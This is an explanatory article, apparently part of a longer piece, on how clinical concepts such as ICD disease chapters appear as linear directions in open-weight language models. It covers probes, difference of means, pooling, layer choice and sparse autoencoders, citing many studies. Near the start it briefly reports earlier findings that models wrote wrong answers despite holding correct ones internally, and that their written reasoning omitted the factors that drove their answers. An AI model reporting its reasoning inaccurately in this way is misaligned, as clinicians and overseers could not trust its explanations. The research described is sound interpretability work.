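# Clinical concepts as linear directions inside open-weight language models

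## What does it mean for a clinical concept to be a direction inside a language model?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers and companies have built medical tools on these models, including programs that assign diagnosis codes or answer questions about a patient's record. A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers study what those numbers represent. Some of them ask whether a clinical concept, such as heart disease or a class of drugs, corresponds to a fixed direction in the space the numbers describe. If it does, a researcher can measure how strongly the concept is present as the model processes a patient's notes, and can try to strengthen or weaken it.

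Nearly all tests of medical models score only the written answers. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, argue that this is too little for software that doctors might use as a medical device. They cite earlier work in which models held a correct answer internally but wrote a wrong one, and in which a model's written reasoning omitted the factors that had driven its answer.

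### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("hypertension" might become "hyper" and "tension"), and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the vector at one token take in information from the tokens before it, and a second step transforms each vector on its own. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting the vector's contents, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In the sentence "The patient denies chest pain", the vector at "pain" starts out the same as for any other use of the word. By the middle of the stack, it can also encode that the pain is in the chest and that the patient does not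 have it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector, entry by entry, with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and adds up the products. Tokens with larger sums are more likely to come next. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ · γ_y), where λ is the final vector for the text so far and γ_y is the stored vector for y. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

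The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 32 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers, while the smallest GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*). A discharge letter of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million numbers in the residual stream of Llama 3.1, counting one vector per token per layer. The eleven models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied have 34 to 64 layers and vectors of 2,560 to 5,376 numbers.

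An activation is the set of values in the vector at a given token and layer. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map and three locate a point in a room, 4,096 numbers locate a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The usual formulas for length, angle and direction still apply there. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, so it shows which way to go but not how far. Vaidyanathan and colleagues represent a whole hospital note as a single point by averaging the activations of all its tokens at one layer.

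All of this requires the model's parameters. A company that offers a model only through a website or a paid interface returns text and keeps the activations on its servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, run it, stop at any layer, and copy or overwrite the activations. Developers can do the same with their own closed models, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2024 when they found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders cannot repeat such work. Independent research on clinical concepts therefore uses open-weight models, and its results may not carry over to the closed models that many clinicians use.

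### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known precursor comes from word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that taking the vector for "King", subtracting the vector for "Man" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "Queen". The step from man to woman is then roughly the same as the step from king to queen, and that shared direction can stand for gender. Such arithmetic is less reliable than this example suggests. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), one popular set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies on an early test but under 30 percent on a larger one.

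In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic stated the general idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

Those papers used "direction" in different senses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three. In the first, pairs of words that differ only in the concept (man and woman, king and queen) all differ by the same vector. In the second, a linear formula applied to the activation gives the probability that the concept applies. In the third, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output without changing unrelated ones. Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected under certain conditions, and found examples in Llama 2 such as male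 and female, or English and French. Their proofs rely on pairs of single words, which suit medicine poorly. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that "king" and "queen" could equally stand for neighbouring playing cards, and that a concept like truthfulness has no single word to swap. Most diagnoses also have no single word to swap, because no one-word change turns a discharge letter about pneumonia into one about heart failure.

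In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) worked with whole statements, which is closer to what clinical researchers need. They fed Llama 2 models simple true and false sentences, such as statements about which country a city is in, and recorded the activations. True and false sentences formed visibly separate groups. The researchers then subtracted the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. Shifting activations along the resulting direction made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adapted this difference of means for disease categories.

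Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, although *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday case. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a reply from Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, who say that "linear" refers to features that add and scale, so a feature can span several dimensions and still count. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a patient's age or the stage of a cancer lies along one straight line.

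A concept also does not have one true direction. In the formula exp(λ · γ_y), multiplying every stored word vector by an invertible matrix A and every final text vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves every prediction the same but can change the angles between concepts. Park and colleagues conclude that training alone does not determine the geometry of the final layer. The vector that carries a concept can also differ from the vector that best detects it. In an illustration in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, so the best detector for "cat" is a different vector, at right angles to "happy".

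A direction also depends on the contrast used to find it. Comparing heart disease with good health may give a different direction from comparing it with lung disease. For this reason, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, treat a concept and its opposite as one unit. Working with Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, they also showed that small samples can give unreliable directions. Two directions computed from separate sets of eight stories per side each sorted unseen stories well, but had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). With 1,000 stories per side, the directions were almost identical from one sample to the next. Marks and Tegmark used more data and still found a large difference between two directions for truth. At one middle layer of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction that separated true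 from false statements about cities was nearly at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. They suggest that the model was partly representing how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found in 23 models that changing the surrounding text shifts each word's activation by its own amount and in its own direction, so a single vector is only a useful approximation.

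Lee and colleagues therefore propose a practical rule that a claim about a linear representation is definite only when it names the model, the layer, the concept and the texts. For example, "At layer 23 of Qwen3-8B, a direction separates circulatory from other diagnoses in these discharge summaries" can be tested and shown to be false, while "Language models represent heart disease as a direction" is too vague to test.

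### Which concepts, and who labels them

Researchers have applied the idea to several kinds of clinical concept. Vaidyanathan and colleagues study categories of disease. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) examines which components of a model hold the knowledge that a drug belongs to a particular class. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) studies patient traits. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model it covers, the researchers could trace gender to a narrow set of activations, while race was more spread out. Other concepts include hazard, meaning that a case needs urgent attention, and the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim, on a scale from very low to high.

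Each of these needs someone to label which texts contain the concept. Hospitals already employ people who do this for diseases. After nearly every patient encounter, a trained medical coder reads the documentation and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard vocabulary for recording diagnoses. The codes form a tree, with thousands of narrow diagnoses at the bottom and broad chapters at the top. A heart attack falls in the chapter on the circulatory system, and pneumonia in the one on the respiratory system. The older American version, ICD-9-CM, has 17 such disease chapters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues look for these 17 concepts in MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records, and call what they find concept centres. Because they use the codes, they don't need to ask a second language model to name each direction, a common shortcut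 that introduces its own errors.

However, coders assign codes for record-keeping and billing, so some codes are copied from earlier visits and others are added for the bill. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore keep only the primary code of each note. As a result, a letter about a patient admitted with pneumonia may describe severe heart failure for half a page and still count as a non-circulatory example. The chapters are also broad. The circulatory chapter includes high blood pressure, heart attacks and strokes, so a direction for the chapter is not a direction for any one of these conditions.

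### Measuring a concept with projection and AUC

The basic measurement for a direction is the projection, which is how far an activation extends along it. For an activation h and a vector v, the projection is (h · v) / ‖v‖, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the length of v. A walker who ends up three kilometres east and four kilometres north of the start has a projection of three kilometres on the direction "east". Similarly, a letter about a heart attack should have a larger projection on a circulatory direction than a letter about a broken wrist. Activation projections have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only when compared between texts.

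The AUC (area under the curve) summarises those comparisons. It is the chance that a randomly chosen circulatory note has a higher projection than a randomly chosen non-circulatory note. For example, three circulatory notes might have projections of 9, 7 and 4, and two other notes 5 and 1. The circulatory note has the higher projection in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.0.

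A high AUC is easy to overinterpret because it doesn't account for how common the concept is. If one case in a hundred is hazardous, even a detector that catches 90 percent of hazardous cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones raises about eleven false alarms for every hazard it catches.

### Decodable, selective, causally used

A good AUC on labelled notes establishes that a concept is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can predict it from the activations. Two further claims often accompany this one, and each needs its own evidence. A direction is selective if it responds to the concept and not to neighbouring concepts, surface wording or the length of the text. The model causally uses the representation if changing it changes the output in the expected way.

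Suppose a researcher collects 500 notes on heart failure and 500 on other conditions, and finds a direction that separates them with an AUC of 0.95. Heart failure is then decodable. But if most of the heart-failure notes come from a cardiology ward whose template has a line for the patient's daily weight, the direction may track the template instead. To check, the researcher needs heart-failure notes from other wards and cardiology notes about patients without heart failure. If the projection rises when the weight line is present but does not change with the disease, the direction is not selective and will fail at a hospital with a different template. Park and colleagues illustrate the general problem with French texts. If these were mostly about men, a classifier trained to detect French could learn to detect men as well.

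Now suppose the direction passes and tracks heart failure through every template. The researcher asks the model for the main diagnosis and, while it runs, shifts the activation along the direction, away from heart failure. The answer stays "heart failure". The model may have reached it by another path, for instance from the name of a drug in the medication list. The concept is then decodable and selective, but this answer does not depend on the direction. The researcher added the classifier, and the rest of the network may not use the same direction. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction, between how a representation forms and how it is used, and note that papers on the hypothesis often conflate the two.

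On real clinical data, a linear classifier can recover information from a model's activations that the model's answers don't reflect. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a linear classifier on the activations of 22 models picked the correct one of four evidence grades 47.1 percent of the time (the median across models). When the models were asked directly for the grade, their median accuracy was 22.2 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), linear classifiers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982, while Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to one set of triage cases caught 47 percent of the hazards. These two figures measure different things, so their difference is not an exact measure of the gap, but a signal that separated the cases almost perfectly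 had little effect on what the model told patients to do.

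## How is a direction computed from labelled clinical text?

To compute a direction for a clinical concept, researchers start with texts labelled as having or lacking the concept. They run each text through the model, copy the activations at one layer, and combine the activations across its tokens into a single vector. A short calculation on the two groups of vectors then gives the direction. The researchers repeat this at other layers, choose one layer, and test its direction on patients whose notes they have not used. The choices they make at each step can change the direction they get for the same concept.

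### Where the labels come from

Hospital codes give researchers labels with little extra work, because coders have already assigned them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took discharge summaries with their ICD codes, removed repeat notes from the same patient, and kept at most 1,000 notes per ICD chapter, which left 8,617. They compared each chapter's notes with the notes of the other 16. The cap keeps common diagnoses from crowding out rare ones, but it also gives the comparison group a different mix of diseases from a real hospital's. A different mix would change that group's average, and therefore the direction.

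Codes cover only what coders record. No ICD chapter marks a case as urgent, so a clinician has to read the case and decide, and clinicians don't always agree. A study from outside medicine suggests how such disagreement might affect a classifier. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles. Three experts had judged whether each sentence was about environmental, social or governance matters. All three agreed on 92 percent of the social sentences but only 87 percent of the governance ones, the lowest of the three topics. Linear classifiers were also least accurate on governance, at about 86 percent against 92 percent for social.

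Researchers can also write the texts themselves, in pairs that differ only in the concept. One version of a short case might describe chest pain that starts when the patient climbs stairs, while the other describes chest pain that starts when the doctor presses on the ribs. The shared content should then cancel out when researchers subtract the model's activations for one group from those for the other.

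A direction computed from pairs of texts that differ in a single detail may work only on such pairs. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) found this with computer programs in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They planted a single bug in correct programs and computed a direction for correctness from the pairs. The direction was 83.3 percent accurate on unseen pairs of the same kind. But when they used it to pick the correct program out of four candidates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A direction computed from correct programs and real failed attempts, which differ from each other in many ways, reached 56.7 percent. On HumanEval, a simpler set of tasks, the single-bug direction scored only about 5 points lower than the other. Clinical cases that differ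 in a single fact may likewise give a direction that fails on real notes, which differ in many ways.

A newer source of labelled text is stories written to order by a language model. Scherbakov and colleagues used them to compute directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness. For each pair, the only human input was one sentence explaining the contrast. A language model then invented a setting and wrote two stories from it, one for each side, so that the setting would cancel out. Repeating this across five languages, ten genres, ten settings and two models gave 1,000 stories per side of each pair and just over two million in total. The stories cost about $500, or 48 cents per pair. At that price, one pair for each of the 17 ICD chapters would cost about eight dollars.

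When the researchers left out one language, one genre or one of the two writing models and tested the directions on the omitted stories, the median AUC was at least 0.993. They also searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for real examples, and found at least one for every pair in each of three model families. However, another language model judged whether the examples fitted, and the concepts came from AI safety, not medicine. Invented stories about patients would probably lack the abbreviations, pasted laboratory values and copied paragraphs of hospital notes, so a clinical version would need the same check on real records.

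The model's own answers can also serve as labels. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models logic puzzles and grouped the activations by each model's answer, correct or not, to find out what the model treats as valid. In a clinical study, grouping notes by whether the model classifies them as circulatory disease would give a direction for the model's version of that category, including its mistakes, rather than for the category as coders applied it.

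### From many tokens to one vector

The calculation needs one vector for each note, but the model produces one for each token. Reducing these to a single vector is called pooling. The simplest choice is the last token's vector, since attention lets it include information from all the earlier tokens. But the model also uses that vector to predict the next token, which at the end of a letter may be part of a signature or a phone number. For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over all the tokens of a note. Scherbakov and colleagues also average, but skip the first 50 tokens of each story.

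Averaging over all tokens dilutes short mentions. If one 20-token sentence in a 1,000-token letter reports a heart attack, it supplies 2 percent of the average. One way to avoid this is to score every token along the direction and keep the highest score, but a single odd token can then decide the result. Researchers can also train a probe to weight the tokens. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a trained vector to score each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and classifies the weighted average. Training this extra vector requires labelled notes.

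With a linear score, projecting the average of a note's token vectors onto the direction gives the same number as averaging the tokens' projections. A researcher who averages can therefore show a clinician which words raised the note's score.

A mean-pooled score also partly reflects how much of a text is about the concept, not only whether the concept is present. Hazenoot and colleagues built artificial ten-sentence paragraphs in which only some sentences were about the topic. The mean-pooled score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of relevant sentences, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for the rule that had been most accurate on single sentences. A letter that reviews an old heart attack at length may therefore score higher than one that reports a new heart attack in a line.

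Direct comparisons of pooling rules give conflicting results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging, in three models. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) includes results for Qwen2.5-14B on several tasks. The table lists both alongside the company-reporting and program-correctness studies.

| Study and task | Measure | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
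| Agarwal: 17 concepts, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens | AUC | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| *Pool Me Wisely*: classifying banking texts | accuracy | 34.5% | 85.4% | 77.8% |
| *Pool Me Wisely*: predicting the next token | accuracy | 91.0% | 53.9% | 25.6% |
| Hazenoot and colleagues: environmental sentences, Qwen3-8B | accuracy | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Hazenoot and colleagues: social sentences, Qwen3-8B | accuracy | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
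| Ribeiro and colleagues: BigCodeBench, four models | accuracy (25% is guessing) | 48–54% | 71–77% | not tested |
| Ribeiro and colleagues: HumanEval, four models | accuracy (25% is guessing) | 65–75% | 50–64% | not tested |

The results for Qwen2.5-14B fit the argument for averaging, because the last token was far better for predicting the next token and far worse for classifying a text. The program-correctness results fit it less well, because the better rule changed with the set of tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token beat the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models it tested.

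The differences in Agarwal's averages look tiny partly because the averages include very easy and very hard concepts. Every competitive rule scored above 0.90 on six concepts, and all of them scored near or below chance on five others. Among the concepts in between, the best rule overall, which pools over windows of the text, beat the last-token rule by 0.042 to 0.113. None of these comparisons used texts as long as a typical discharge summary, so the support for averaging over long notes comes mostly from the argument about what the last token does.

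Averaging also makes classifiers less sensitive to prompt wording. Researchers often wrap a text in a question or instruction before running the model, and the wording affects the activations. When Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven wordings on the governance sentences, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points for last-token classifiers and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for mean-pooled classifiers, depending on the model.

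### Four ways to compute the direction

The difference of means needs only the average vector of each group:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The direction is μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average vector of the notes with the concept and μ₀ is the average vector of the notes without it. Suppose a model used vectors of only three numbers, and that cardiac notes averaged (2, 1, 0) and other notes (0, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 0, −1), with length √5, or about 2.24. A new note with the vector (1.5, 3, 0.5) has a projection of (1.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 − 0.5 × 1) / 2.24 = 1.12. The midpoint between the two averages, (1, 1, 0.5), has a projection of 0.67. The new note's projection is higher, so the note is classified as cardiac. Its second number, 3, is unusually high but doesn't affect the projection, because both groups average 1 there.

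The method picks up everything that differs between the groups on average. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the difference in means approximately isolates the concept when the other components have similar means in both groups. Cardiac patients are older than most other patients, so a cardiac direction from raw hospital notes will partly reflect age. A few extreme notes can also skew the mean, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists a variant that replaces the mean with the geometric median to limit this.

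The difference of means ignores how much notes vary within each group. Suppose that in both groups the three numbers have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25. The first number differs by 2 between the groups, but it also has a standard deviation of 2 among notes of the same kind. The third differs by only 1, but its standard deviation is 0.5, so it is the more reliable sign. Dividing each difference by its variance takes this into account:

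(2/4, 0/1, −1/0.25) = (0.5, 0, −4)

This variance-weighted direction points about 56 degrees away from the difference of means. If the numbers are normally distributed and independent, it separates the groups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the difference of means. The new note still counts as cardiac, because its projection of −0.31 is above the midpoint of −0.37. But it lies only a tenth of the way from the midpoint to the cardiac average, compared with four tenths along the difference of means.

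In general, the variance-weighted direction is w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies within the groups and how the numbers vary together. Statisticians know it as the Fisher discriminant. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Researchers usually have fewer notes than dimensions, and S then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant λ to each variance:

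w = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

As λ grows, the variances have less effect and the result approaches the difference of means. With λ at 1.75, the average variance in the example, the direction is (0.35, 0, −0.5), between the other two. Researchers can't use the same λ for every model because the variances differ too much in scale. In the Llama model that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01, and in the Gemma model it was 4,000 to 7,000.

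The second method, the logistic probe, learns its direction from individual notes. It turns a weighted sum of the activation into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible by minimising −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the notes, where y is 1 for notes with the concept and 0 for the others. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. The weight vector w is the direction. Because the probe uses every note, not just the two averages, it can separate the groups better when the averages do so badly, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains.

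A linear probe exploits any clue that predicts the label. With fewer notes than dimensions, it can usually separate the training notes perfectly even if the labels are random, so careful studies add control tasks with meaningless labels. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when the notes are separable, the direction depends on the regularization penalty. As the penalty vanishes, the probe approaches the direction with the widest gap between the groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues train one such classifier for all 17 chapters at each layer. They treat its score as an upper limit on what any linear method could read at that layer, and don't use the classifier as their account of the concept.

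Some clinical labels are grades, such as the strength of evidence behind a treatment. A researcher can number the grades from 0 (very low) to 3 (high) and predict the number with ridge regression, which finds the w and b that minimise

Σ(y − w · h − b)² + α‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. If X holds the activations, one row per note, and y the grades, both after subtracting their averages, the solution is w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The result depends on α, the scale of the activations and how the grades are numbered. The numbering treats the step from very low to low as equal to the step from moderate to high, and clinicians may not see it that way. Ridge regression also works on yes-or-no labels, where it gives the same direction as the variance-weighted formula above, with λ equal to α divided by the number of notes.

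The last method is principal component analysis, which needs paired texts. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the vector of the text without the concept from the vector of the text with it, which gives a difference d. The first principal component is the unit vector v along which these differences vary most, so it maximises

Σ(v · (d − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. It has no natural sign, so the researcher needs labelled examples to decide which end stands for the concept. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the risk: the component keeps only the largest source of variation, and if the paired texts differ more in length or formatting than in the concept, the concept is lost. The difference of means has the opposite weakness, because it keeps the concept but mixes in everything else that differs.

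Subtracting d̄ can also remove the concept itself. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, −1), their average is (2, 0, −1), the same as the cardiac direction in the example. Subtracting it leaves only (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the first component is (0, 1, 0), at right angles to the direction the researcher wanted. Without the subtraction, the first component is (2, 0, −1) scaled to length one. The version in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) skips the subtraction. Over 102 combinations of concept and model with closely matched pairs, its scores differed from those of the difference of means by only about 0.007.

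### Choosing a layer and scoring held-out patients

Each layer gives its own direction. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, at about 44 percent of the model's depth. They later tested ten depths, and in every model the AUC at the chosen layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best.

Most researchers search for the best layer, and the result depends on the texts they use for the search. Ribeiro and colleagues computed a direction at every layer and kept the one that did best on a validation set, which they did not use to compute the direction or report the result. For the direction from planted bugs, the layer that best separated the bug pairs gave 19.6 percent on BigCodeBench. When they chose the layer on validation tasks from BigCodeBench itself, the same method reached 32.9 percent. The best layer in hindsight would have given 36.8 percent. A researcher who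 computes a direction from stories or short cases should therefore choose the layer using real notes if the direction will score real notes.

Hazenoot and colleagues trained a ridge classifier at every layer except the earliest, which gave 31 to 59 classifiers depending on the model, and then trained a logistic classifier to combine their scores. This avoids choosing a single layer and uses more of the information in the model, but the result is no longer a single direction that someone could inspect or add to the activations.

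The final test must use patients whose notes were not used in any earlier step. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split their notes into two halves by patient, computed every direction and chose every setting on one half, and reported results only from the other. Splitting by note is not enough when a patient has several, because letters from successive admissions repeat the same history, often word for word, and a classifier could score well by recognising the patient.

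The cut-off between positive and negative scores also has to come from the first half. To measure the effect of breaking this rule, Hazenoot and colleagues set the cut-off for one of their methods on the test sentences, and accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average and by 3.8 in the worst case. The AUC needs no cut-off, but a hospital alert does. The midpoint in the worked example is a sensible cut-off only if cardiac and other notes are about equally common.

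### Which method works best?

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, scores methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model towards it. According to Sadeghi and Becker, it showed that a trained probe and the difference of means can detect concepts equally well but have different effects when used for steering. The difference of means also beat sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many learned features, on both tasks. Because of that result, Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep the plain difference of means as a baseline, though they build their main directions from sparse autoencoder features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of the result. When they selected and labelled the features with supervision, steering with them came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining.

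Agarwal compared four methods across the 17 concepts and all the pooling rules. The average AUC was 0.737 for the difference of means, 0.731 for logistic regression, 0.706 for principal component analysis and 0.591 for RepE, which normalises each pair's difference. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of pooling, because the gap between the best and worst methods was about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token.

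Agarwal's averages need some caution. Scores for causation and hedging were about 0.4, worse than guessing, which may point to a fault in how the test handled its matched texts. The only concept close to medicine was depression in Reddit posts, which was among the easiest, with a score of 0.954. The negative examples were mental-health posts from which Agarwal had removed the telltale words for depression, so a simple search for those words might have done well too.

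For program correctness, Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the difference of means worked better than principal component analysis on both sets of tasks. The best options for the other design choices (token position, prompt wording and model) differed between the two sets.

In the company-reporting study, Hazenoot and colleagues compared linear probes with concept vectors from the Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that trains a non-linear predictor and extracts the directions that most affect its predictions. Across four models and three topics, the probes were more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.3 points when both methods used the same training and test sentences. The difference was statistically significant in five of the 12. The best probes came within 0.6 to 3.3 points of classifiers that other researchers had trained for these topics. Probes trained on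 100 labelled sentences matched concept vectors trained on 1,000 in seven of the 12 cases.

The probes combined dozens of layers with trained weights, while the concept-vector scores were simple averages over layers, so the comparison does not show that one probe direction beats one concept vector. On governance, a logistic classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs had an AUC of 0.894, higher than every concept vector but below the best probe (0.913).

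The best method also depends on what the direction is for. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along the whole range from the variance-weighted one to the difference of means, and compared their steering effects at equal disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was. The worked example shows why. Multiplying each number of the variance-weighted direction (0.5, 0, −4) by its variance gives back the difference of means, (2, 0, −1). The first vector detects cardiac notes efficiently, while the second is the change from an average other note to an average cardiac note. A probe and a difference of means can also give different answers in medical question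 answering, so a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

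## Can clinical directions be found without labels?

The difference of means and the linear probe can find only concepts that someone has already named and labelled. To learn which clinical concepts a model represents, including any that medical coders don't record, researchers need a method that starts from unlabelled text. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training an SAE requires no labels, but interpreting its directions still requires information from people, coded records or another language model.

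### Superposition

An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. The ICD alone lists thousands of diagnoses, and a model must represent much more than diagnoses. According to the superposition hypothesis (Elhage et al., 2022), models fit in more concepts by letting the concepts' directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the concepts occur together.

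For example, two numbers can represent three concepts if heart failure has the direction (1, 0), asthma (−0.5, 0.87) and pregnancy (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the other two. A text about heart failure at strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). Its projections on the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ignoring the negative values recovers heart failure exactly. If the text is about heart failure and asthma, both at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. Both conditions are still detected, but at half their strength. In thousands of dimensions, most directions overlap much less, so several concepts can be present at once with little confusion.

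Overlap also makes the individual numbers of an activation hard to interpret, because each one mixes several concepts. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a model that assigns ICD codes and highlights the words behind each code. When it assigned the code for a postoperative wound infection, it highlighted the word "and", which looked like a mistake. When the researchers split the vector for "and" into components, they found one for wounds that fail to heal.

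### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and gives every direction in the list a score, and most of the scores are zero. Researchers call the list of scores the sparse code, z. The decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of the activation, ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

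ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets low scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its score on a given token.

Suppose activations have three numbers and the dictionary has five features. One feature stands for raised troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Another stands for blood-pressure medication and has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3.1, 5.2, 1.5), the encoder gives troponin a score of 5, medication a score of 2 and the other three features zero. With offsets of zero, the decoder computes

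5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5.2, 1.6)

The first and third numbers in the copy are each off by 0.1, and two named features now describe an activation that a human reader could not interpret.

The original training loss has two parts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared error of the copy, which is 0.02 in the example. The second is the sum of the scores (here 5 + 2 = 7) multiplied by a constant λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could use many features at once to make a perfect copy, and the features would be no easier to interpret than the activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

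Because the penalty grows with the scores, training pushes them below their true values. If a feature's true strength is 5 and λ is 0.1, the loss for a score of s is (5 − s)² + 0.1s, which is lowest at s = 4.95. Two newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting how many features are active instead of how strong they are. TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, leave scores above it unchanged, and set the rest to zero. The JumpReLU loss replaces ‖z‖₁ with ‖z‖₀, the number of active features. Because this number changes in jumps, it has no useful slope for training to follow, so developers use an approximate one.

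The two rules can keep different features. Suppose the encoder's raw scores are 5 for troponin, 2 for medication, and 0.4, 0.1 and −1 for the other features. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 5 and the 2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 3 for medication and 0.3 for everything else keeps the 5 and the 0.4. JumpReLU can also use many features on one token and few on the next, while TopK uses at most k features on every token.

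### The open Qwen and Gemma dictionaries

Each layer of a model needs its own SAE, and *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of training one at about $1,000 to $4,000 in rented computing time. Most clinical researchers therefore depend on SAEs that the models' developers release.

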